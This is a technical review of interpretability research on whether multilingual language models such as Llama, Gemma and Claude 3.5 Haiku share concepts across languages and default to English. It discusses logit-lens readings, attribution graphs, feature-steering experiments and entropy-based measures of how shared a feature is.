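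On the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The pattern was the same in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. So when the models translated "fleur" into Chinese, "flower" appeared in the intermediate layers, although the task didn't involve English.

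Wendler and colleagues stopped short of concluding that the model translates through English, though the result looks that way. They measured how closely the residual stream lines up with the directions that determine token scores. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the alignment was about 20% of a typical token's until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30% as Chinese replaced English. Much of the middle layers' content therefore has little to do with any particular next word, in English or any other language, and the logit lens can't detect it.

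"Do Llamas Work in English?" proposes that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, and that English words lie closest to these concepts because the model saw so much English in training. This is the origin of the view that languages share a common space inside a model and that this space is biased towards English.

Some of the apparent bias toward English may come from the model's token vocabulary. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English, whereas in the other languages English generally rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is smaller when the model has a token for the whole word.

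### English for nouns and verbs

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make key decisions in a space shaped by English. They had four open models each write 720 sentences, and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B.

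Aya was trained on 23 languages, the most of the four models. Schut and colleagues suggest that multilingual training and larger model size both reduce routing through English. But Aya has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B and still had a lower share, so size can't be the whole explanation.

The detour through English also depended on the type of word. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not for "du" or "le". Across the generated sentences, nouns and verbs often had English precursors, while prepositions and determiners rarely did in Llama and Aya.

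To test whether this affects the output, Schut and colleagues added steering vectors to the models' activations. They computed a vector for a topic, such as animals, from sentences in one language, then used it to push a sentence in the same or another language towards that topic. If the models represented concepts without a bias towards any language, vectors computed from French and English sentences should steer French output equally well. The English vectors generally worked best, even when the output was in another language.

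This is better evidence than the lens readings because it involves changing what the model writes. But it has another possible explanation. A model trained mostly on English may represent topics more clearly in English text, so English sentences may give a better estimate of a direction shared across languages. Vectors for the same concept were in fact fairly similar across languages, although each also had a component specific to its language.

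Schut and colleagues also blended a model's internal states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch. Blending did not significantly reduce accuracy and mainly changed the language of the answer, most often to English. This is consistent with the model representing the fact in a form shared across languages and the language separately, with a bias towards English in the output.

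They offer two ways to reconcile their results with those of Wendler and colleagues. A model might encode a concept in a form shared across languages but rely on an English-centred one when it generates text. Or the results might differ because Wendler and colleagues studied prompts with one correct token, while open-ended writing allows many continuations. The antonym prompts used to study Claude are also short questions with an obvious answer, so they may show more sharing across languages than writing an essay in French would.

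### The privileged position of English in Claude's graphs

Lindsey and colleagues discuss both studies and take a position close to that of Wendler and colleagues. They conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses "genuinely multilingual features", especially in its middle layers, but that English is privileged in the connections between these features and the output.

One sign that English is the default is that the shared "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on "large" or "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages. Answers in other languages depend more on an extra feature that promotes a particular word in that language, such as "say large" in French.

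The other sign is that the English quotation-mark features, unlike the French ones, have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the "say large" features of their own language. They seem to work mainly by double inhibition, suppressing something that would suppress the English answer.

Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a feature that promotes words for "large" in Romance languages such as French, and makes them less likely in other languages, especially English. The strongest negative edge from one English quotation-mark feature leads to this Romance-language feature. The effect has three steps:

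1. The English quotation mark activates the English quotation-mark feature.
2. That feature reduces the activity of the Romance-language feature.
3. The Romance-language feature then lowers the score of "large" by less, so "large" becomes more likely.

Suppose the Romance-language feature would have an activation of 2.0 without the English quotation mark. Each unit of activation adds 1.0 to the score of "grand" and subtracts 0.5 from the score of "large". If the quotation-mark feature reduces the activation to 0.5, "grand" loses 1.5 points and "large" gains 0.75 (−1.5 × −0.5). In this example, the quotation-mark feature raises the score of the English word "large" without being directly linked to it.

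This arrangement makes sense if English is the default, because the model can then choose English without a strong signal but must still avoid switching to other languages.

But the evidence for this part of the account is thin. Lindsey and colleagues give only one example of double inhibition and don't report an intervention that isolates it. Their language swaps used the same strengths in each direction, so the swaps don't show whether English is easier to produce. A more direct test would suppress the French language features without adding any others. If English is the default, Claude should then tend to answer the French prompt with "big", unless other cues in the sentence keep the answer in French.

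The French graph also provides some evidence that Claude doesn't literally translate from English. If Claude first chose the English word "large" and then translated it, an English output feature should lead to the French one. The published diagram instead shows shared "say large" features leading to "say large" in French. However, the diagram is heavily simplified, so it could leave out a weak path through English.

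### Why a shared feature can look English

The shared features' strong connections to English words might also explain the logit-lens results. The lens multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, and a feature's direct effect on an output token depends on the same matrix. If shared features write most strongly in the direction of English words, the lens will show English in the middle layers, whatever the prompt's language.

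In this invented example for the French prompt, the model first activates a shared feature and later a French output feature:

| Contribution to the score | "large" | "grand" | Chinese for "big" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared "say large" feature | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| "Say large" in French | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

If these are the only possible words, the lens gives "large" a probability of 74% and "grand" 16% when only the shared feature has contributed. After the French feature contributes, "grand" rises to 80% and "large" falls to 18%. The example contains no English-specific feature, and the shared feature would play the same role for a Chinese prompt, so the change from English to French in the readings doesn't show that the model translated a word.

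Wendler and colleagues make a geometric version of this argument for Llama-2, proposing that English words receive higher probabilities because they lie closer to the shared concepts. Lindsey and colleagues report the stronger connections to English in Claude but don't use them to explain the logit-lens results, so linking the two findings is an inference. Researchers could test it by running the logit lens on Claude's French prompt and calculating which features contribute to the score of "large".

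The inference also fits the difference between word types. "Lac" expresses a concept that English and French share, so a shared feature could make "lake" appear in the lens. "Du" depends on French grammar and often has no single English equivalent, so there is less reason to expect an English word.

However, the inference doesn't show whether the shared concepts follow English distinctions. French distinguishes a "fleuve", a river that flows into the sea, from a "rivière", which usually flows into another river, while everyday English calls both a river. If Claude used one river feature for both French words and didn't preserve the difference elsewhere, that would suggest that English had shaped its concepts as well as its output. The antonym prompts can't test this because all three languages have ordinary words for "small" and "large".

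### Later evidence for an English default

Later studies support some kind of English default in other models, although its strength seems to depend on training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first word of models' written reasoning. Qwen-3 shifted towards English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking, two models adapted to Japanese. The study describes such readings as suggestive rather than causal.

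Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested the order of events by changing models' internal states. They found passages that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the residual stream at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied it from a good run on an unrelated passage.

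When the good run was a translation into English, copying its state at layer 16 of 34 switched most outputs to English. The effect was not measurably different when the state came from an unrelated passage instead of the same one, so this signal concerned the language and not the content.

The content began to matter at layer 17. In a separate multiple-choice reading test, copying the state from a correct answer to the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying from an unrelated question never raised accuracy much above chance. Most switches to languages other than English worked only from layers 22 to 24, and less often. Two other models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same order at different depths.

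Qian and Scherrer conclude that models first carry a default signal for English, then the content, and only later the final language. If this is right, the English signal can't be a finished English answer that is later translated, because it is active before the content is available at the same position.

But in the good runs of these pairs, the model had been told to translate into English, so the experiment shows that an instruction to write English takes effect early. It does not show that the same signal is present when the model is asked for Khmer. The logit-lens readings are consistent with the researchers' order of events, but have the limits already described.

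Their study also suggests why Claude's graphs might understate the role of English. At the layer where the switch begins, copying whole states put 76% to 97% of Gemma's outputs into English, while changing a few selected sparse autoencoder features put only 0% to 5% into English. If Claude has a similar signal spread over many weak features, pruning could remove much of it from an attribution graph, and error nodes could hide some of it.

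Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found another possible sign of a default. They trained small multilingual models, including one with no English in its training data that still developed shared features. In these models and in a Llama model, dominant languages had fewer features that were active on a large share of the language's tokens. The researchers suggest that English needs fewer such features because it is the default output, which would fit the weak direct effect of Claude's English quotation-mark features. But they cite the Claude study for this interpretation, so it isn't independent support.

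### What "language of thought" adds

In its announcement, Anthropic writes that Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages", which it says suggests "a kind of universal 'language of thought'". Anthropic hedges this claim with "sometimes", "suggests" and "a kind of", but the claim still goes further than the paper.

The paper describes shared features with English as the default output, but the announcement doesn't mention that English is privileged. Someone who read only the announcement could conclude that Claude forms a thought in a neutral medium and then translates it equally into any language. The graphs also don't show a completed thought followed by translation, because features for the language of the text are active in the first few layers, before the antonym features.

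"Universal" is also a strong word for evidence from English, French and Chinese, three widely written languages. The experiments don't show whether the same features work for Tagalog, which the announcement names as one of Claude's languages, or for a language with very little training text.

In philosophy, "language of thought" usually refers to Jerry Fodor's hypothesis that thinking uses mental symbols that combine according to rules, as words do in a sentence. The feature swaps offer limited support for something similar in Claude, but they are too few to show a general system of rules.

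The announcement also suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and use it in another, but the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested only what the model had already learned. To test the claim directly, researchers could train a model on new facts in French and then ask it about them in Chinese.

A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studies internal representations linked to words a model could say. Its method, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens, which assumes that every layer represents information in the same way. The Jacobian lens corrects for differences between layers by estimating how a change at one layer affects the words a model produces now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. In the paper's experiments, suppressing these representations left a model fluent but made complex internal reasoning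 harder.

This complicates the idea that thought takes place before language, because it suggests that some of a model's reasoning depends on representations tied to words. It doesn't show that those representations are English, since a direction linked to the token "large" could also be used for French and Chinese, as in the invented example. If most of the 1,000 prompts are in English, the averaging itself could favour English words.

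The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a test from this research that used a Spanish passage. After the researchers manipulated the word-linked representations, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish but called the language French and attributed the text to Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The representation Claude uses to name a language can therefore differ from the processing it uses to write in that language, so asking Claude which language it thinks in would not be a reliable test.

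## Tests of the same claims in other models

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so other researchers can't rerun its experiments on Claude. They have instead looked for the same patterns in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some applied circuit tracing to existing models such as Google's Gemma. Others trained small multilingual models, which let them control how much training text they used in each language.

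### Circuit tracing in Gemma

In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for computing attribution graphs and changing features. The announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, mentions early work on multilingual representations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It refers readers to a demo notebook and gives no results itself.

The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues includes Gemma-2-2B's graph for 'Le contraire de "petit" est "', the French prompt from the Claude study. It presents the graph as an example, without an interpretation or an intervention. This graph alone couldn't show that Gemma shares features across languages, because that requires graphs for the same prompt in other languages.

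Hanna and colleagues also studied a Spanish prompt, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Fact: Michael Jordan plays), which Gemma-2-2B continues with "baloncesto" (basketball). They used per-layer transcoders instead of a cross-layer transcoder. Their graph contains one group of features for basketball and another for Spanish or other non-English text. The model's layers are numbered 0 to 25. The basketball group starts in layer 1, while the 13 features in the language group are all on the last token, in layers 17 to 25.

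The researchers then set the language features to −2 times their normal activation while the model wrote a continuation. This changed the output from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics". The text was still about basketball but now in English, so the model seems to represent topic and language at least partly separately.

This resembles the missing test of whether Claude defaults to English, because Hanna and colleagues suppressed one language without adding another. Gemma then switched to English. However, some of the suppressed features respond to non-English text in general, and reversing those could have the same effect as adding English features. The researchers also give only one sampled continuation. Since they didn't compare this graph with an English one, the experiment doesn't show that the basketball features are shared.

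Swaps like those in Claude can also work in Gemma. For the question about Dallas, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. The model's top answer changed from Austin (44%) to Sacramento (30%).

### English and Arabic names in Gemma

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, uses the same library to compare how the model recognises famous names in English and Arabic. Its author began with two English prompts, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and the same sentence about an invented "Michael Batkin". They found 4,697 features that were active only on the Jordan prompt and added them to the Batkin prompt at several strengths. They then did the same with Arabic versions of the prompts, tracking the Arabic word for "ball":

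| Strength of the Jordan features | "Basketball" in English | "Ball" in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 3.4% | 18.7% |
| 1× | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| 2× | 12.5% | 5.2% |

At 2×, "basketball" became the model's top answer for a person who doesn't exist. The Arabic features worked at 1× but failed at 2×. The author interprets this as a sign that Arabic circuits are more fragile, though not for every name. Arabic features for the Eiffel Tower still worked at 2×, although the model placed the tower in Dubai.

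The two columns don't measure quite the same thing. The Arabic names for football and basketball both start with the word for "ball", so a higher probability for that word doesn't show that the model was predicting basketball, Jordan's sport. The author also acknowledges that Gemma may simply have been trained on too little Arabic.

A control experiment casts doubt on whether these features specifically drive the answer. Removing all 4,697 features on the English Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by 29 points on average, so most of the drop came from removing so many features at once.

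The test closest to the Claude swaps added English Jordan features to the Arabic Jordan prompt, at matching positions and five times their normal strength. "Ball" was still the top answer, but its probability fell from 42.6% to 30.4%. This is weak evidence either way about whether the languages share features, because the Arabic prompt was already about Jordan and even a successful transfer would have left the answer unchanged. Adding the features to the Arabic prompt about Batkin would have been more informative.

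When the author strengthened the Arabic features to 3× or more, the model produced words from other languages, including the German "gegen" and the Spanish "contra", which both mean "against". The author suggests that Arabic features are entangled with features for other non-English languages. Alternatively, the model could have a shared feature for "against" and have failed to select the right language. Neither explanation has much support, since the English experiment also produced nonsense at 5×.

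### Training models with different amounts of English

Harrasse and colleagues trained nine models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese:

| | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Parameters | about 178 million | about 69 million |
| Text | web pages | simple stories, translated into all five languages |
| Training tokens | 3.55 billion | 1.37 billion |
| English share | 90%, 70%, 50%, 20% or none | 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% |

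The other four languages split the remaining text equally. In the larger model with 90% English, each made up 2.5% of the text, or about 89 million tokens, compared with 3.2 billion for English. The researchers also studied Llama-3.2-1B, an existing model from Meta.

The researchers tried to keep other sources of bias out of the comparison. Every model they trained used the same token vocabulary, built from equal amounts of text in each language. They also trained the CLTs on equal amounts of each language, so that English features wouldn't be learned in more detail just because the training data contained more English.

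Even when 90% of the training data was English, the models predicted text in the other languages fairly well. Harrasse and colleagues interpret this as evidence that what a model learns in one language helps it in others. But the 89 million Arabic tokens, for example, might be enough on their own for a model to predict Arabic that well. To check, they could train a model on only those tokens and see whether it does worse on Arabic than the multilingual one.

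### Scoring a feature by its languages

To measure sharing, Harrasse and colleagues gave each feature a score based on entropy, which measures how evenly something is spread. They collected short sequences of 16 tokens and counted how many sequences in each language activated the feature. If $A_l$ is the count for language $l$, the language's share of the feature's activity is

$$p_l = \frac{A_l}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}}$$

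and the feature's score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

Dividing by log 5 keeps the score between 0 and 1. Three invented features, each active on 100 sequences, show how it works:

| Feature | English | French | German | Arabic | Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

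For feature B, the sum is −(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.4 log 0.4 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.05, using natural logarithms. Dividing by log 5 (1.61) gives 0.66.

The entropy score describes a single feature across many unrelated texts, while the overlap in the Claude study compares a text with its translation. A feature for the digit 7 or for line breaks could therefore have an entropy score close to 1 without representing any shared concept. The Claude study's baseline of unrelated paragraphs would remove much of the effect of such common features, but the entropy score has no such baseline.

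The researchers scored each layer by averaging its features' scores, weighted by how often each feature is active, so a few very frequent features have a lot of influence. Suppose a layer has nine features with a score of 0.9, each active on 1% of tokens, and one French feature with a score of 0, active on 12% of tokens. The simple average is 0.81, but the weighted average is (9 × 0.9 × 1 + 0 × 12)/(9 + 12) = 0.39. So a layer can have a low score even if most of its features are shared.

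The size of the CLT also matters. The CLTs for the 12-layer models have about 295,000 features in total, roughly a hundredth of the number in Claude's. With so few features, unrelated words in different languages can activate the same one. Harrasse and colleagues noticed this in the earliest layers, where features that mostly respond to one token often respond to other, unrelated tokens. They therefore based their main results on only the 100 sequences that activated each feature most strongly. This lowers the scores, especially in the early layers, so their curves start low partly because of that choice.

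### Where sharing peaks, with and without English

In the 12-layer models, the score is fairly low in the first layers, rises sharply in the middle and falls again near the output. The pattern is similar whether English makes up 20% or 90% of the training text. It also matches the pattern of overlap found in Claude, even though the researchers used a different measure and much smaller models.

The model with no English has the same curve, which peaks in layers 5 and 6. Its training text was split equally between French, German, Arabic and Chinese, so its shared features can't be English concepts, except for any it learned from traces of English in web pages in those languages. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need English to develop features that several languages share.

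But it doesn't settle whether Claude's shared features are essentially English. A model could develop language-neutral features when no language dominates its training text and English-centred ones when most of that text is English. The similar curves in the models with 20% and 90% English don't rule this out, because the entropy score only measures which languages activate a feature. A feature that classifies rivers as English does would score as high as one that classifies them as French does, if text in all five languages activated each feature equally.

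The 4-layer models have similar scores in all layers, with no peak. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to appear. That is plausible, since a 4-layer model has only two layers between its first and last. But these models were trained on simple stories instead of web pages, so depth may not be the only reason. Testing a 4-layer model trained on web pages would help separate the effects of depth and training data.

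The score for Llama-3.2-1B also rises and then falls across the layers, but it jumps in the last one. The researchers think this jump may be an artefact of training the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because some features in that layer have tiny activations that hardly affect the reconstruction but greatly affect the score. The overlap measurement in Claude has a similar weakness.

### Whether the architecture explains the sharing

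Harrasse and colleagues conclude that a shared space in the middle layers is "a fundamental architectural property, not an artifact of English dominance". The model without English supports the claim that English dominance doesn't explain the shared space, but the evidence does not establish that the space is a fundamental architectural property.

The 4-layer models are also transformers but don't show the pattern, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee it. It is also hard to attribute the pattern to the architecture because the researchers didn't compare transformers with another kind of network. All their models learned to predict the next token in text about broadly similar things in several languages. Using one feature for "water" across those languages may be an efficient way to do that, whatever the network's design.

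An untrained transformer would be a useful control. If its middle layers also had the highest scores, the architecture or the measurement would explain part of the curve. Another test would be to train a model on texts that have almost no subjects in common across languages, such as French legal texts and Chinese recipes. If sharing fell sharply, the content of the training text would matter more than the architecture.

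The study also includes only one model without English. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully examined how much their results depend on random variation between training runs, and that their findings may not extend to models above 10 billion parameters.

### Overlap with English in the training text

Some of the researchers' own results suggest that the training text does affect sharing. They compared sets of frequent features associated with different languages. About 77% of the features in each of the other languages' sets were also in the English set when English made up 20% of the training text, and 84% when it made up 90%. The non-English sets overlapped more with one another than with the English set, at 89% on average in the model trained on 20% English, but this difference almost disappeared in the model trained on 90% English. Harrasse and colleagues conclude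 that English acts as a point of convergence when it dominates training.

These numbers call for caution because the paper's definition can't produce them. Under that definition, a feature belongs to a language if it is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could therefore belong to two languages only if its sequences were split exactly in half between them. The overlap should be close to zero, so the researchers presumably used a different rule.

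In the small models trained on 90% English data, Chinese and Arabic overlap by 86.6% but French and German by only 78.1%. This is also surprising, because in Claude, English and French overlapped more than either did with Chinese. The small models' figures may therefore reflect something other than shared meaning, such as how frequent the features are. The rise from 77% to 84% could still be real, but it is weak evidence until the researchers clarify how they calculated it.

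### Function words and the opposite of "men"

Harrasse and colleagues also traced circuits for particular sentences. When the next word carried a meaning, as in "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", they found groups of features shared across languages in the middle layers, and more language-specific groups in the earlier and later layers.

The circuits for predicting function words, by contrast, remained largely language-specific. This was true of prepositions, which come next in "It was a piece" and "J'ai bu une tasse" (I drank a cup), and of determiners such as "the". Using the logit lens, Schut and colleagues had found a similar difference between types of word. The answers to the antonym, colour and capital-city prompts used with Claude are all words with a clear meaning, so these prompts probably favour sharing across languages.

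Grammar isn't always language-specific, though. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence that models use the same circuit in English and Chinese. They compared grammatical processes the two languages share with processes that differ between them. This distinction may matter more than the one between function words and other words.

The closest match to Claude's antonym prompt is 'The opposite of "men" is "', which the researchers tried in all five languages. They found two competing circuits. One uses features for men and women and leads to "women", while the other copies "men" from the prompt. In the model with 90% English, the Arabic prompt didn't activate the men-and-women features, and the model failed. The Arabic prompt did activate them in the models with 50% English or less. Claude may have a similar copying circuit, since it repeated "petit" when Kamath and colleagues inhibited its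 "opposite" features.

To test this explanation, Harrasse and colleagues strengthened the men-and-women features and suppressed the copying ones. This produced the right answer in every example the model had failed, but they tried strengths of up to 30 in each direction and picked the best. The men-and-women features could also promote the word "women" directly, without reasoning about opposites. Strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amounts would show how easily such a search succeeds.

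The Arabic failures show why a shared circuit doesn't guarantee equal performance. A model may have features for the right concept, but an Arabic prompt may activate them too weakly or not at all. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues raise the same issue by asking whether a model that answers a factual question correctly in English but not in another language lacks the fact in that language or has it but can't access it.

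The way text is split into tokens seems to be part of the problem. Harrasse and colleagues found that 89% of the Arabic word fragments in their vocabulary have no meaning on their own, compared with 58% for English. The Arabic word for "radar", for example, is split into the equivalent of "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The first layers have to put such words back together before the model can use their meaning. Claude does the same with "contr" and "aire", but this step probably takes up a larger share of a model with only 12 layers.

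The researchers also fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on Arabic, Chinese and German, and compared its CLT features before and after. The features changed most in the late layers. This fits the idea that the shared middle layers already work for these languages and most of the improvement comes from turning concepts into words. But fine-tuning might change the late layers most for any kind of text, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with more English text to rule that out.

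### Early and late language features

In the model with 20% English, Harrasse and colleagues found a few features for each language that are active on 50% to 100% of that language's tokens. In their attribution graphs, the ones in late layers largely determine the language of the next word.

The researchers tested these features by setting one language's features to zero and adding another's, using activations from a translated prompt. This moved the right word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking, but making it the top answer usually required changing other features or trying several strengths. The paper's conclusion that such changes "reliably shift the model's output language" is therefore generous.

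The three language experiments differ in where researchers intervened and how strongly:

| Model | Language features changed | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | first few layers | old ones to −5×, new ones to 6× | right answer in the new language, in three out of three swaps |
| Gemma-2-2B | layers 17 to 25 of 0 to 25 | old ones to −2×, none added | English continuation |
| Harrasse and colleagues' models | late layers | old ones to zero, new ones added from a translated prompt | right word rises in the ranking but usually isn't first |

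Claude may choose its language in the same way as the models Harrasse and colleagues studied, despite the difference between early and late features. They also found some early features that indicate the language after an opening quotation mark, though not consistently in other kinds of text, and found that the late features get their signal from early features and from the tokens. One set of features could therefore detect the language and another apply it to the output.

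Claude also has late language-specific features, but the ones in its diagrams, such as "say large" in French, depend on the concept too. It may have general features for French output that the simplified diagrams leave out. Its much larger CLT could also have split a general French feature into many narrow ones. The full graphs would be a better place to look for such features than the diagrams.

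The swap in Claude may have worked better because it came earlier and was stronger. A change in the first few layers can affect more of the later computation than a change near the output. The small models may also know the right word less well in some languages. Trying both kinds of swap in the same model, at the same strengths, would show how much location matters.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for late language features. The researchers examined Llama-3.2-1B in 15 languages, using existing SAEs with about two million features in total. They kept only features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text samples for at least one language. They counted a feature as specific to one language if it was less than half as active in every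 other. For example, a feature active on 60% of French tokens would count as French if it was active on 20% of Italian tokens, but as shared by both if it was active on 40%.

Researchers found 540 language-specific features, mostly in the middle to late layers, and a similar distribution in Gemma 2. Suppressing the features for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on other languages. Strengthening them could make the model write in that language even without a prompt. The features therefore affect the model's output as well as identifying the language of a text.

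One result from Andrylie and colleagues seems to conflict with the studies of Claude and the small models. They found features shared by 9 to 15 languages mostly in the early to middle layers, while the other studies found a lot of language-specific processing in the first layers. The most likely explanation is that Andrylie and colleagues counted only very frequent features. Features for a single word, which make the first layers look language-specific in the other studies, are far too rare to pass their 10% threshold.

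### Comparing larger models

None of these studies tests Anthropic's claim that sharing increases with model size. Harrasse and colleagues compared models of two sizes, but these were also trained on different text, and Llama-3.2-1B differs from both in almost every respect.

Researchers can now use open models to test whether larger models share more features across languages. Hanna and colleagues' library supports transcoders for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models with 270 million to 27 billion. Researchers could measure how much the features for a paragraph and its translation overlap at each size within a family. Models in the same family are more alike than Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 18-layer model, so size would be a more convincing explanation for any difference in overlap.

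The relevant evidence for newer Claude models would be the same overlap measurement, made with comparable cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Anthropic's later test with the Spanish passage didn't measure how many features Claude shares across languages.
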